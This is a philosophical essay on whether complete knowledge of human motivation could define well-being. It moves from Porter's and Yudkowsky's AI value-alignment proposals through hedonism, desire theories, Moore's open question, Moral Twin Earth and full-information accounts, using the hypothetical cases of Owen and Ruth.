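# Could complete knowledge of human motivation define human flourishing?

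## What does it mean to define flourishing by human motivation?

A person flourishes when their life goes well for them. Philosophers more often call this well-being, and they have disagreed since antiquity about what it is. Some say it is pleasure, while others say it is getting what one wants, friendship and knowledge, or the full use of human abilities. Psychologists and neuroscientists study what moves people, which seems closely related. If they could one day explain and predict every emotion, desire and piece of reasoning in any person, they might also know what a good human life is, or they might know only what people are like.

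In 2012 Mitchell Porter, a participant in online discussions of AI safety, turned the more hopeful view into a practical proposal. He wanted to know what values to give an AI far more capable than its makers, so that its actions would be good for people. Researchers would first use cognitive neuroscience to work out how humans actually make choices. People often reason badly by standards they themselves accept, and wish they acted on different motives, so the researchers would then correct the human decision procedure wherever it fell short of its own standards. Porter classed this correction as a conceptual problem in reflective decision theory, the study of how an agent should examine and revise its own way of deciding. The result would be a utility function, which ranks outcomes by how strongly the corrected procedure favours them. Finally, AI engineers would build a machine that valued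 outcomes according to this ranking. The outline came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose "coherent extrapolated volition" is roughly what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster.

Others who liked the idea, including Paul Christiano, had suggested adopting whatever values an emulated human would eventually settle on. An emulation is a simulation of a particular mind, detailed enough to think and respond as that person would. Porter objected that this left the hard part to people who did not exist, and he expected that non-human AI would probably arrive before anyone could emulate a brain. He compared the task with making an AI friendly to *C. elegans*, a tiny roundworm. One would find out how the worm decides, settle how to combine the interests of many worms, and build the machine, and nobody would think to consult simulated worms. Porter granted that humans are much harder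 and involve new factors, but he saw no fundamental difference.

The new factors may be larger than Porter allowed. Humans, unlike worms as far as anyone knows, have opinions about whether they are living well, and they also argue about the standards by which Porter hoped to correct their decisions. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, published the same year, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) drew on much the same sciences, including the psychology of motivation, moral psychology and neuroeconomics, and found evidence that human values are complex and difficult to specify. They too recommended an idealised version of human preferences.

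### Three separate claims

The thought that a finished science of motivation would define flourishing, and spare everyone the trouble of emulating humans, contains three claims:

1. *Attainability*: people can obtain a complete account of motivation, meaning a true theory that explains and predicts every human emotion, desire and inference, together with the facts about each person that it needs as input.
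2. *Definition*: such an account would fix what flourishing is.
3. *Replacement*: anyone who had such an account would have no need to emulate humans in order to find out what is good for them.

We can test these ideas on an imaginary man named Owen. At nineteen he was an exceptionally gifted cellist who wanted above all to play for a living. At twenty-five, after a run of failed auditions, he stopped, and over the next few years the wish faded. He is now fifty and runs a hardware shop. He enjoys the work, likes his friends, and says truthfully that he is content. Has his life gone as well for him as it could have, or has he missed something?

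Suppose neuroscientists have a complete account of human motivation. They can predict how Owen would feel on picking up the instrument again and every word he would say about it. They still disagree about whether his contentment makes up for the music he gave up, because nothing in the account settles that question. And they can calculate what he would think after ten years of reflection only by working through those years moment by moment, which amounts to emulating him. Here attainability holds, but definition and replacement fail.

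In a different version of the case, the best life for Owen simply is the life he would choose after those ten years of reflection, so facts about his motivation do determine the answer. But the outcome depends on details of his brain that no instrument can recover, and even if one could, the calculation would again be an emulation. Of the claims, only Definition is true in this version.

Replacement can also hold on its own. Suppose nobody can obtain the account, and it would not settle what is good for Owen even if somebody had it. It could still be true that anyone who had the account could use a short calculation to find an emulated Owen's reply to any question. With the account, emulating him would then be pointless, because emulation would produce only his replies. Neither method would show whether those replies were correct.

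Porter argues against emulation on grounds of difficulty and timing. Even if he is right that researchers should study human decisions directly, they might finish that study without an answer about Owen. Likewise, progress in neuroscience is evidence for attainability but has little bearing on the other two claims.

### What each theory of well-being would need

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry, well-being is what is ultimately good *for* a person, as distinct from what is morally good or beautiful. Some philosophers avoid the word "flourishing" because it can suggest that nature has set people a goal, but this report uses it without that implication. A theory of well-being has to answer two questions: which things make a life go well, and what makes those things good for the person. Neither question is about causes. Clark's *Philosophical taxonomies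 of well-being* compares the difference to that between asking what health is and asking whether smoking is bad for it. A discovery that shopkeeping keeps men like Owen cheerful would answer a causal question, like the one about smoking.

**Hedonism.** Hedonists hold that well-being consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham thought the value of a pleasure depended on its duration and intensity, so his followers would want the complete account to include an hour-by-hour record of Owen's pleasures and pains, and a forecast of those he would have had as a cellist. If the concert career would have brought mostly anxiety, he did well to stop. The account would also have to establish what pleasure is, since eating a hamburger and reading Shakespeare have no obvious feeling in common. One suggestion is that pleasures are the experiences people want to continue. J. S.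 Mill thought that some pleasures are also better in kind, as shown by what competent judges choose when they have known both kinds. Owen has known both the cello and the shop and doesn't want to go back, which by Mill's test is evidence for the shop, unless twenty-five years away from the cello disqualify him as a judge.

The record would give no reason to think that pleasure alone matters. Robert Nozick imagined a machine that gives people whatever experiences they like while they take the illusion for reality. If Owen were on the machine, selling imaginary hinges to imaginary customers, his record of pleasure could be exactly the same as in real life. According to *The Elements of Well-Being*, people can feel satisfied with their lives while deluded about almost everything except whether they feel satisfied. Nozick thought plugging in would be a serious mistake. Hedonists can answer that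 the reluctance to plug in is a useful habit of mind, because people who believe that games or books are worthwhile in themselves become absorbed in them and so get more pleasure from them. Psychologists could test whether the belief has that effect. If it does, that would weaken the case for trusting the belief but would not show that it is false.

**Desire satisfaction.** Desire theorists hold that people do well to the extent that they get what they want. *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (Heathwood, 2014) explains that, on the standard versions, this requires only that the thing wanted comes about; the person need not feel anything. Owen wants his friends to be loyal, and whether they are is a fact about them. So even on this theory, which relies most heavily on motivation, a complete account of his mind would not be enough to determine how well he is doing.

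A desire theorist would need to learn from the account how strong Owen's desires are and which things he wants for their own sake rather than as a means. The theorist may also need to distinguish two kinds of desire. The psychologist Kent Berridge argues that the brain can produce wanting without liking, and that this helps to explain addiction. Heathwood suggests that a desire theorist might count only desires whose object truly appeals to the person, and leave out mere dispositions to go and get things. Neuroscience could help by showing which of Owen's desires are of each kind.

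Even with complete knowledge of human motivation, someone would still have to decide which desires count toward flourishing. Derek Parfit imagined an injection that causes a strong craving for another injection every morning, with free supplies for life. If well-being is the sum of satisfied desires, the addict gains every day. Parfit preferred theories that count only desires about one's life as a whole, or a large part of it, and most people do not want a life of injections. A full description of the addict's brain would include both the morning craving and the wish not to be an addict, but it would not settle which one to count.

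Owen gets nearly everything he wants, so the desire theory implies that his life is going well, and critics see this as a flaw in the theory. He stopped wanting the cello because he could not have the career. People who give up desires to fit their circumstances seem unfortunate even if they satisfy the desires they have left, and Heathwood concedes that the desire theory may be unable to account for this. A defender could appeal to the wish Owen had at nineteen. One version of the theory disregards a past desire only if it was conditional on the person still wanting the thing when the time came. A complete account of motivation could establish whether Owen's wish was conditional in this way. The claim that this is the right rule for past desires is of a different kind, as is the proposal to count what he would want if fully informed.

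A desire theory of this kind also reveals a difficulty for Porter's plan, which starts from human choices, because people sometimes choose what is worse for them. Robert Adams gives the example of a person who tells the truth because she loves truthfulness, though doing so leaves her much worse off and benefits nobody else. If Owen had given up the cello to nurse a dying parent, an exact model of his decision would capture what he valued but would not settle whether the choice left him better off. An AI that adopted idealised human values might therefore serve many ends besides human well-being. That could be an advantage of the plan, but it means that finding out what people value and finding out what is good for them are separate tasks.

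**Objective list theories** hold that several goods, typically including knowledge and friendship, improve a life whether or not the person wants them. A science of motivation would contribute less to these theories. It could help with particular goods, but the list itself would have to come from somewhere else. Friendship, for example, consists partly of motives, so the science would show whether Owen's friends are fond of him or just want the discount. In 2011 the psychologist Martin Seligman proposed a list of positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. Owen has positive emotion and relationships but little accomplishment, at least of the kind he once aimed for. How much that matters depends on how the goods weigh against one another, and T. M. Scanlon doubts that anyone will produce a theory of such comparisons, because they vary so much with context.

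Critics call the lists élitist. Hybrid theorists reply that the goods on the list benefit only people who enjoy or want them, which makes facts about motivation relevant again. On this view, more cello-playing would not benefit Owen unless he came to enjoy it or want it again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry says that people decide what goes on the list by reflective judgement, and that hedonists and desire theorists have nothing else to rely on either, even when they bring in empirical evidence.

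**Perfectionism.** A bare list doesn't explain why its items are good for people. Perfectionists such as Thomas Hurka, who follows Aristotle, say the items are good because they perfect human nature. If acquiring knowledge is part of that nature, then knowledge belongs on the list. A perfectionist would want facts about Owen's capacities more than facts about his wishes, and would give little weight to his contentment.

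The verdict on Owen depends on which nature matters. If it is the nature he shares with all human beings, a rare musical gift may be no part of it, and running a shop with good judgement might exercise his reason as fully as playing the Bach suites. If it is his own individual nature, he has let a large part of it go to waste. The complete account would describe both natures equally well, but it would give no reason to think that perfecting either is good *for Owen*, rather than just making him a more impressive example of a human being. Critics have raised the same doubt about Aristotle's argument that the human good lies in exercising reason well.

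Four theorists with the same complete file on Owen could therefore still disagree about him. Their disagreement does not refute the definition claim. If desire theorists are right, facts about what he wants and what he got determine how well he is doing, and the other theorists are mistaken. But so far nothing in the file seems to prove that the others are mistaken.

### Four senses of "define"

How much this matters depends on what a person who sets out to define flourishing is trying to do.

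They may be analysing the concept, spelling out what competent speakers already mean. Clark calls theories descriptive when they aim only to tidy up and make explicit what people thought all along. A complete account of human reasoning would help with this, since it would include how people reason about what is good for them. But it would do little to settle Owen's case, because hedonists and perfectionists can share the concept of what is good for a person, and must share it to disagree about him.

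They may instead be proposing a new use of the word "flourishing". Clark argues for revising the ordinary view of well-being partly because it may not help people who want to measure and improve well-being. Scientists with a complete account of motivation could say that they will use "flourishing" to mean the satisfaction of idealised desires, and nobody could call this definition false. But Owen's sister, who thinks he should have kept playing, would still ask her question in other words.

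When psychologists and economists define well-being, they are often choosing a way to measure it. Plant (2025) observes in *Can I get a little less life satisfaction, please?* that social scientists and policymakers increasingly treat life satisfaction surveys as the best measure available. A typical survey has people rate their satisfaction with their lives from 0 to 10. In an earlier working paper, *Life satisfaction and its discontents*, Plant estimates that this takes thirty seconds or less, while dividing the previous day into episodes and scoring each one takes about forty minutes. Owen would presumably give himself a high number. So might his opposite in Plant's paper, a painter who is miserable from poverty and rejection but firmly judges that life as an accountant would be worse for him. Plant denies that well-being consists in life satisfaction but still thinks the surveys are worth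 running, because a quick measure can provide information about well-being even if it measures something else.

People can come to treat a measure of welfare as a theory of what welfare is. A. C. Pigou, an early welfare economist, held in 1920 that the elements of welfare are states of consciousness, and he proposed to measure them indirectly, through people's desires and the money they would pay. According to Heathwood, later welfare economists dropped the states of consciousness and took preference satisfaction to be welfare itself. This was a new view of what welfare is, and better measurement alone could not have shown it to be correct.

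A definition can also state what something is, as when chemists discovered that water is H₂O. They could not have learned this by reflecting on the word "water". Some philosophers who want to fit value into the natural world make the same kind of claim about a person's good. On one version, which Heathwood describes, being beneficial for someone is the same property as being an object of that person's desire. If such an identity holds, a complete account of motivation would already contain what we need to identify flourishing, though under another name. The definition claim requires this sense of "define", because the dispute about Owen could continue even after someone supplied an analysis of the concept, a new usage or a convenient measure.

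The comparison with water fails in one respect. Chemists could start from samples that everyone accepted as water and look for what they had in common. Researchers studying the nature of flourishing would have to start from lives. The rival theories mostly agree, in broad terms, about which lives go better and which worse; nobody thinks that a life of unrelieved agony goes well. But pleasure, satisfied desires, friendship and the use of one's abilities tend to occur together in the lives that everyone admires, so those lives are poor evidence about which of these things is flourishing. Lives that have some of them without the others, like Owen's, would be more useful, but there is no agreement about how well those lives go.

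## Do facts about motivation imply anything about what is good?

The theorists who disagree about Owen may not have found the right argument yet, but David Hume and G. E. Moore each gave a reason to think that no argument from facts like those in Owen's file could settle the matter. We can apply their reasons to the simplest version of the definition claim, that flourishing is getting whatever the complete account describes one as motivated to seek.

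### Hume's gap and Moore's question

Hume remarked in his *Treatise of Human Nature* that writers on morality begin with statements about what is the case and then, without comment, start telling people what they ought to do. He could not see how anyone could deduce an "ought" from an "is". Philosophy Now's *Hume on Is and Ought* explains this as a rule about words: premises with no moral words in them cannot yield a conclusion that has some. Applied to flourishing, the argument runs:

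1. The complete account consists of statements about what people feel, want and think, and why.
2. No set of such statements entails, by logic alone, that anything is good for anyone.
3. So the complete account does not entail, by logic alone, that anything is good for anyone.

The account would contain value words, since it would include facts such as that Owen's sister believes he ought to have kept playing. But "ought" appears there only as part of what she believes, and the fact that she believes it doesn't imply that she is right or wrong.

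Anyone can make the inference valid by adding the premise that what a person is motivated to seek is good for them. The dispute is then about whether that premise is true. It is uncertain how much Hume himself meant to rule out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy*, the dominant reading in the twentieth century was that no evaluative conclusion follows from purely factual premises. Other readers think Hume meant only that reason alone could not have given people the ideas of virtue and vice, which they first get from feelings of approval and disapproval. On this reading, once people have these ideas, they can draw moral conclusions from facts about how a character trait affects people, as Hume often did.

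The philosopher Francis Snare observes that even on the stricter reading, Hume has to assume that no factual statement is itself evaluative. Defenders of the definition claim reject that assumption. They can also point out that "there is H₂O in the glass" does not entail "there is water in the glass" by logic alone, even though water is H₂O.

Moore's argument concerns meaning. In 1903 Moore, in *Principia Ethica*, argued that nobody can define "good" in other terms. Bruno Verbeek has laid the argument out in steps, which we can adapt:

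1. Suppose that "good for a person" means the same as "what that person is motivated to seek".
2. Then anyone who asks whether something Owen is motivated to seek is good for him has failed to understand the words, like someone who asks whether bachelors are unmarried.
3. But people who understand the words perfectly well can ask this question and be unsure of the answer.
4. So the two phrases do not mean the same.
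5. The same test defeats every other definition in psychological terms, so no such definition is correct.

Moore tried the test on a more sophisticated proposal, that the good is what we desire to desire. It has some appeal because it would exclude the morning craving of Parfit's addict, who wishes he did not have it. Moore replied that we can still ask whether it is good to desire to desire a thing. That question differs from whether we desire to desire to desire to desire it, which no one has in mind when asking the first.

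Moore also objected to how people defend such definitions. In "The Subject-Matter of Ethics," the first chapter of *Principia Ethica*, he imagines a philosopher who defines good as whatever people desire and tries to refute a rival who defines it as pleasure. The philosopher can prove that people desire things besides pleasure, but this is a psychological fact and doesn't refute the rival's definition. A complete account of motivation would supply the same kind of proof. If it showed that Owen has wanted many things other than pleasure, a hedonist could accept this and still hold that only the pleasure did him any good.

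Critics have mostly attacked the claim that the question stays open. William Frankena objected that this claim begs the question, because someone who accepts the definition will deny it. Others observe that a correct definition can surprise people who have used the word all their lives. *Analytical Descriptivism Revisited* (2002) quotes Frank Jackson's comparison with a long addition, where a person can sensibly doubt the total even though the figures determine it. Moore's defenders reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore’s Moral Philosophy* (2005), that a correct definition normally comes to look obvious to people who accept it. This does not happen with "good", because a lifelong hedonist who says that pleasure is good still thinks she is making a claim that others could dispute. That reply seems right, and it makes a strong case that the definition claim is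 not true simply because of what the words mean.

### A discovery about what flourishing is

Naturalists, who hold that facts about value are natural facts of the kind science can study, may accept these points about words and still hope to discover that goodness is a natural property, as chemists discovered that water is H2O. Moore did not distinguish concepts from properties, so he had no ready answer to the claim that "good" and some natural term refer to the same property.

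Richard Boyd explained how such an identity might work in "How to be a Moral Realist" (1988), the classic manifesto of Cornell realism according to Lenman's *Science, Ethics and Observation* (2013). On Boyd's theory, a word such as "good" refers to whatever property causally regulates people's use of it. H₂O prompted people to say "water" long before anyone knew its composition. Likewise, some property of lives may have led people to call lives good, and to correct their mistakes, before anyone could describe that property. Boyd's theory would strongly support the definition claim. A complete account of human reasoning would explain why people judge lives as they do, so it would show which property regulates their use of the word "flourishing", and on Boyd's theory that property is flourishing.

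Peter Railton, another naturalist, holds in *Moral Realism* (1986) that moral inquiry is continuous with empirical inquiry and that moral properties may be reducible to natural ones. He thinks naturalists have to show how evaluation could play its usual role within an empirical theory, and then challenge sceptics to offer something as plausible, because he does not think anyone can prove the link between fact and value. In *Facts and values* (2003), he distinguishes moral value from the kind of goodness that makes a life good to lead. His own proposal about a person's good appeals to what they would want if fully informed.

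Derek Parfit thought the comparison with water fails. The idea of water is the idea of whatever stuff explains how lakes and rivers behave, which leaves a gap for chemists to fill. Parfit found no such gap in the idea of goodness. Boyd's theory does supply one, since it takes goodness to be whatever regulates the use of "good". Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons devised a thought experiment, Moral Twin Earth, to show that this is a mistake.

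Horgan and Timmons borrowed the idea from Hilary Putnam, who imagined a planet just like Earth except that the clear liquid in its lakes is not H₂O. When the inhabitants say "water is not H₂O", they are talking about their own liquid and contradict nobody on Earth. In Horgan and Timmons's version, a different property regulates how people on the other planet use moral words. Philosophy, et cetera's *Moral Twin Earth* (2011) gives the example of "right", which on Earth might refer to whatever maximises happiness because that is what regulates praise and blame here.

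The same story works for flourishing. Suppose that satisfied desire regulates the use of "flourishing" on Earth, while the exercise of talent regulates it on Twin Earth. In both places people use the word when they choose careers, bring up children and worry about their friends. A visitor from Twin Earth meets Owen in his shop and says he isn't flourishing, but his friends say he is. On Boyd's theory both statements are true, because the speakers mean different things by the word, as they would by "water". Yet they seem to disagree about Owen, and they would give him opposite advice. If they do disagree, the word cannot refer to whatever regulates its use. Freiman (2014) says in *Goodness and Moral Twin Earth* that a successful version of the argument would defeat the naturalist claim that natural facts entail moral ones.

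Naturalists have continued to defend their view. *Return to Moral Twin Earth* (2002) argues that the Moral Twin Earth example leaves out too much and is no longer convincing once the details are filled in. It also suggests a compromise in which moral judgements describe natural properties but the last "ought" before action expresses an attitude. Jorn Sonderholm tried to discredit the intuitions that the example prompts, and Horgan and Timmons defended them in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*.

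A determined naturalist can deny that the visitor and Owen's friends disagree. But scientists on the two planets could find out which property regulates each planet's word, compare results, and still want to know which property to hope for in their children's lives. Boyd's theory of reference would not help them decide, even if it is correct.

### Supervenience and Jackson's disjunction

Nearly everyone in these debates accepts that value supervenes on natural facts, so two lives can't differ in how well they go unless they also differ in some natural way. If Owen is flourishing, so is any exact double of him in an exactly similar world. This may seem to imply that anyone with enough facts can tell how well Owen is doing.

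If what is good for a person depends on natural facts, a complete description of his mind might not include all of them. Knowing that value depends on these facts also doesn't tell us how it depends on them. Suppose that whether a lamp in a locked room is on depends only on the positions of a thousand switches. A person could know the position of every switch and still not know whether the lamp is on. Horgan and Timmons (1992), in *Troubles on moral twin earth*, add that realists owe an explanation of why value depends on natural facts, and think that philosophers can explain how the mental depends on the physical.

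Frank Jackson tried to get more out of supervenience in *From Metaphysics to Ethics* (1998). *Necessarily Coextensive Predicates and Reduction* divides his argument into two steps, one to show that moral properties are descriptive and another to find out which descriptive properties they are. For flourishing, the first would go like this:

1. Take one possible life that goes well. Describe it and the whole world around it in purely descriptive terms, leaving nothing out. Call the description D₁.
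2. By supervenience, any life that fits D₁ goes well.
3. Do the same for every other possible life that goes well, to get D₂, D₃ and so on.
4. Join all the descriptions with "or". A life goes well if and only if it fits D₁ or D₂ or D₃ or one of the rest.
5. If two terms necessarily apply to exactly the same things, they pick out the same property. So flourishing is the property of fitting one of these descriptions.

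The list in the fourth line may be infinite. Brandom points out in his notes on Jackson that the number of possible worlds is presumably infinite, and that Jackson does not assume that any rule could generate all the descriptions. The fifth line is also open to doubt. A triangle has three equal sides if and only if it has three equal angles, but equality of sides and equality of angles seem to be two properties. A non-naturalist could say the same about flourishing and the long disjunction. Suikkanen, in *Non-Naturalism*, explains that on this view, after God has made a world with all its natural properties, he still has to create the moral properties and the laws that connect the two. Jackson's supporters think this extra act of creation is unnecessary. Williamson (2001), in *Ethics, supervenience and Ramsey sentences*, objects instead that the argument needs a stronger form of supervenience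 than the one Jackson cites, and that the stronger forms are easier to doubt.

Even if every step is sound, someone still has to pick out the lives that go well before anyone can describe them. A hedonist would include the pleasant ones and a perfectionist the accomplished ones, and each would end up with a legitimate disjunction. Owen's life might be in only one of them. The hedonist and the perfectionist could both accept that flourishing is a descriptive property and still disagree about which one it is.

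Jackson's second step is supposed to help with this. He would collect the principles that people would hold about ethics after full debate, replace the ethical words with blanks, and look for the properties that fit the blanks. A complete account of human reasoning might predict how the debate would end. Williamson doubts that only one set of properties would fit. If the principles are weak enough that some set is sure to fit, several sets may fit. The uncontroversial principles, such as "agony makes a life worse", would fit pleasure and satisfied desire equally well.

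Good lives might also share no descriptive pattern. *Naturalism and Normativity* notes that Jackson accepts this possibility and allows that people may need ethical language in practice. Without such a pattern, nobody could learn to recognise a new good life from descriptions alone. People would still have to think about how well lives go.

David Chalmers is more hopeful. In *Constructing the World* he argues that a small set of basic truths is enough to work out all the others. More exactly, according to the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, for every truth, one can know without further experience that it holds if the basic truths do. Chalmers's usual base contains all the truths of microphysics and of conscious experience, the thinker's own place and time, and a statement that there is nothing more. He calls anything that follows from the base in this way scrutable.

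Moral truths are one of Chalmers's hard cases, but he claims that they are scrutable on every plausible view of ethics. Some realists hold that we cannot know moral truths from non-moral ones. Chalmers finds this position unattractive because he thinks the best reason to be a moral realist is that people seem to know some moral truths. If necessary, he would add normative truths to the base, which would save the thesis but give up the idea that descriptive facts are enough. *Unscrutable Morality* (2020) objects that Chalmers confuses the claim that moral truths are scrutable from his base with the claim that they are scrutable from non-moral truths. Realists might also say that people learn moral truths partly from other moral truths.

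Scrutability does not require definitions. Most people can see that someone who reads the right time off a stopped clock doesn't know the time, although philosophers have found knowledge very hard to define. Similarly, a wise reader of Owen's file might be able to tell how well Owen is doing without defining flourishing. The file would then settle the question for that reader, but careful readers may not all reach the same verdict.

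### Two readers of one file

Owen's sister, Ruth, is a marine biologist. She works most weekends and has let nearly all her friendships lapse. She is often lonely and doesn't much enjoy the work from day to day, but she is extremely good at it and would choose it again knowing exactly what she would sacrifice. Leila and Martin have both read the complete file on her. They agree about every feeling she has had and every choice she would make, but Leila thinks Ruth's life is going well and Martin thinks it is going badly.

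The complete account would cover Leila and Martin too. It might trace his verdict to a lonely childhood and hers to a teacher she admired. This would explain why they disagree without showing who is right.

Suppose two people have read a complete file on human motivation and still disagree about what is good for humans. Realists about well-being say that at least one of them is mistaken. A naturalist would add that the mistake is about a natural fact, even though both have read the file correctly, just as two people could agree that a glass contains H₂O but disagree about whether it contains water. A non-naturalist like Moore would say they disagree about a further truth that isn't in the file.

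Railton argues that evidence and argument alone cannot force anyone to accept even the claims of science. If reason only helps us achieve our ends, then what it is rational to believe depends partly on what we want. So if Leila and Martin had all the evidence and still never agreed about Ruth, that would not prove that there is no fact about her. But scientists who disagree can often name an observation that would help, while Leila and Martin have nothing left to observe.

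Expressivists think that Leila and Martin are expressing attitudes to Ruth's life rather than describing it. Moore noticed a problem with the simpler view that they are *reporting* their attitudes. "I approve of her life" and "I disapprove of it" can both be true, so Leila and Martin wouldn't be disagreeing. C. L. Stevenson avoided this problem by saying that moral judgements express feelings, which can conflict without being true or false. Two people in a car who want to drive to different towns are in conflict even if neither has made a mistake. Expressivists can easily explain why the file doesn't end the argument, because Leila and Martin can agree about all the facts and still want different things for Ruth.

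In *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, Clarke-Doane (2026) makes the related argument that someone who knew which properties were normative could still wonder whether to consult them in deciding what to do. In Clarke-Doane's view, only non-cognitivists, including expressivists, avoid this problem, and only if they treat "what ought I to do?" as the question of what to do. Everyone else faces a practical form of Moore's open question. For example, Ruth might accept that a different life would be better for her and still ask whether to live it.

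Error theorists hold that there are no moral facts, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* explains. If they extend this to well-being, they will say that Leila and Martin are both wrong, since each claims that Ruth's life has a kind of value that, in their view, no life has. But they don't have to extend it, because a person can consistently believe that nothing is morally required and that toothache is bad for people.

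### Can science determine values?

Sam Harris, a writer trained in neuroscience, argued in *The Moral Landscape* (2010) that science can determine human values. He thinks values concern the well-being of conscious creatures, and that well-being depends on facts about the world and the brain. He pictures possible ways of living as a landscape with peaks of well-being and valleys of misery. He says there may be many peaks, but that this would not make them less real. A review in The New York Review of Books describes him as insisting that science will one day show people the way to the good life.

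Brian Earp disagrees, arguing in *Science cannot determine human values* that science can inform moral reasoning but that the moral premises have to come from philosophy and common sense. Harris's premise that values concern well-being would be one of these. Ryan Born made a similar criticism in the essay that won Harris's public contest for the best refutation of his book. Harris answered with a long rebuttal, according to *Sam Harris and the Moral Landscape Challenge* (2014) on the blog Why Evolution Is True.

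Harris defends his premise by comparing well-being with health. Nobody thinks medicine is unscientific because it assumes that health is worth having. He also points out that scientists assume the value of evidence and logic, as a reader of the same blog noted in a discussion of *Sam Harris replies to critics* (2011). In *Clarifying the Moral Landscape*, Harris admits that the book's subtitle, *How Science Can Determine Human Values*, has become an "albatross", because many people think of science in terms of academic titles and budgets. If he counts all careful reasoning about facts as science, his dispute with Earp is partly verbal, since Earp uses the word in its common sense.

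Granting Harris's premise does not settle the disagreement between Leila and Martin. They both want Ruth to have a high level of well-being, but they disagree about whether she has it. The comparison with health does not help them, because health raises the same problem. Physiologists can tell a marathon runner what her training will do to her heart and knees, but they have no formula for whether a stronger heart and worse knees make her healthier overall. Harris's argument is stronger where people agree that a life is going badly. Scientists can then find out why and what would help, which is often the most urgent thing to know.

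### Street's evolutionary argument

Sharon Street's work suggests that a complete account of human motivation could unsettle people's values. In "A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value" (2006), she starts from the claim that natural selection has strongly influenced what people value. Parents who cared whether their children survived left more descendants than parents who didn't, and most people now take it for granted that their children's survival is good. A complete account of motivation would presumably include many such explanations.

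Street then asks realists, who believe that some truths about value hold independently of what anyone values, how those truths are related to the evolutionary pressures. If they are unrelated, it would be an extraordinary coincidence if selection had led people to the right values. If realists say that selection favoured ancestors who could detect what was truly valuable, they are making a scientific claim, and Street thinks it is a poor one. An explanation of why people can see cliffs has to mention cliffs, because those who failed to notice them fell off. But to explain why people love their children, it is enough to say that the love helped the children survive, without saying whether their survival was also good.

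A naturalist could reply that flourishing is a natural property our ancestors had good reason to notice, such as bodily health, so there is no coincidence. Street answers that the naturalist relied on judgements about which lives go well to pick this property, and that natural selection influenced those judgements too.

She thinks that value depends on the attitudes of the creatures who do the valuing, not that nothing is good for anyone. Her view conflicts with Martin's if he thinks that friends would be good for Ruth whatever her attitudes. It also makes the complete account much more relevant to what is good than Moore would have allowed, because the account would describe the attitudes on which a person's good depends. But Ruth's attitudes conflict, which raises the same question as the addict's desires did. On Sunday evenings she badly wants company, and by Monday morning she is glad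 to be left alone with her work.

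## Is a person's good what they would want if fully informed?

Ruth wants company on Sunday evenings and solitude on Monday mornings. One way to decide between these desires is to ask which she would keep if she knew everything relevant about both ways of living. According to full-information accounts, a person's good consists in what a fully informed version of her would want, or would want her to want. Philosophers have worked on this approach more than on any other attempt to derive a person's good from her motivation. It also gives a complete account of motivation a specific use, which is to work out what Ruth would want if she were fully informed.

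### From Sidgwick's forecast to Railton's advisor

These accounts start from cases in which someone wants the wrong thing out of ignorance. In an essay co-written by the pseudonymous crazy88, someone wants to drink from a glass because he thinks it holds water, but it holds bleach. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, imagines wanting to see a man hanged and then learning that the man is the defence attorney, not the accused. In both cases, information would change the desire, seemingly for the better.

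In 1874, Henry Sidgwick considered the idea that a man's future good is what he would desire now if he accurately foresaw the consequences of every action open to him. This solves the bleach problem, because he would foresee the harm. Sidgwick wanted the man to foresee these consequences emotionally as well as intellectually, since people can know a fact about their future without knowing what living with it would be like.

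Informed desires can still conflict. Ruth may know exactly what a season at sea and a weekly dinner with friends would be like, and want both, even though she can't do both at once. In 1971 John Rawls applied the test to whole plans of life. On his view, a person's good is the plan she would choose after careful reflection, given the relevant facts and a sense of what carrying it out would be like.

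People also fail to respond to facts they already have. Owen may know that his failed auditions were mostly bad luck and still flinch at the sight of a cello. In 1979, Richard Brandt proposed a remedy called "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person calls the relevant facts to mind vidily, repeatedly, and at moments when they could make a difference. Brandt counts a desire or aversion as rational if it would survive this treatment. The treatment uses only facts and logic, with no praise, threats or moral language, so that nobody can introduce value judgments. If it removed Owen's aversion, he might find that he wants to play again.

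What a fully informed person wants for herself may be a poor guide to what is good for her as she is now. Someone who wants to see a film would benefit from looking up the times, but her fully informed counterpart has no desire to do so because she already knows them. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well Being, and Reasonable Desires*, gives the example of an uneducated labourer whose informed self has learned mathematics and come to enjoy proving theorems. The informed self may want very much to work on a hard problem, but that desire has little to do with what would be good for the labourer.

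Peter Railton (1986) treated the informed self as an advisor to the actual self. He proposed that a person's good is what he would want himself to want if he considered his actual situation while "fully and vividly informed about himself and his circumstances" and made no mistakes about facts or about the means to his ends. On this view, the informed film-goer wants her ignorant self to check the times, and the informed mathematician can recommend darts. Rosati's *Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) describes the ideal behind such theories as a bird's-eye view of all one's possible lives.

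Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition applies a similar idealisation to humanity as a whole. Besides knowing more and thinking faster, the idealised people would be more like the people they wish to be and would have spent longer growing up together. An AI would rely on the wishes they had in common. In a comment on crazy88's essay, Yudkowsky explains how this might work for one person. The AI first builds an accurate model of that person's choices, which predicts that he will drink the bleach. If the AI can separate what he ultimately values from what he believes, it can replace his beliefs with its own better ones, and the model then predicts that he would choose water. Yudkowsky expects a real model of human decisions to be very messy, and thinks it would be hard to get coherent advice out of one.

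Railton was defining a person's good, whereas Yudkowsky wants a way for an AI to find out what people value. As crazy88 points out, a definition has to give a plausible answer in every case, but a method of finding out can still work if it makes some errors. An objection might therefore defeat Railton's account but not Yudkowsky's proposal.

### Can one advisor know every life?

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that the full-information approach is unworkable. One of his objections is that a person's outlook changes over time, so there is no single informed Owen. The informed versions of the cellist of nineteen, the young man who stopped playing and the shopkeeper may give conflicting advice. Picking one of them seems arbitrary. Combining them would mean weighing a wish at nineteen against a wish at fifty, which may be as hard as weighing the wishes of two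 different people. A defender could reply that all the informed Owens would agree, but would have to show that this is true.

Two more objections concern how the advisor learns about the lives he compares. Sobel thinks that people can evaluate some lives only by living them, and that living one may leave a person unable to experience another without bias. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, illustrates the second objection with first kisses. After many kisses, a person can't find out what the next one would have been like as a first. Similarly, an Owen who has had thirty years of concerts can't discover what the shop is like for a man who has had none.

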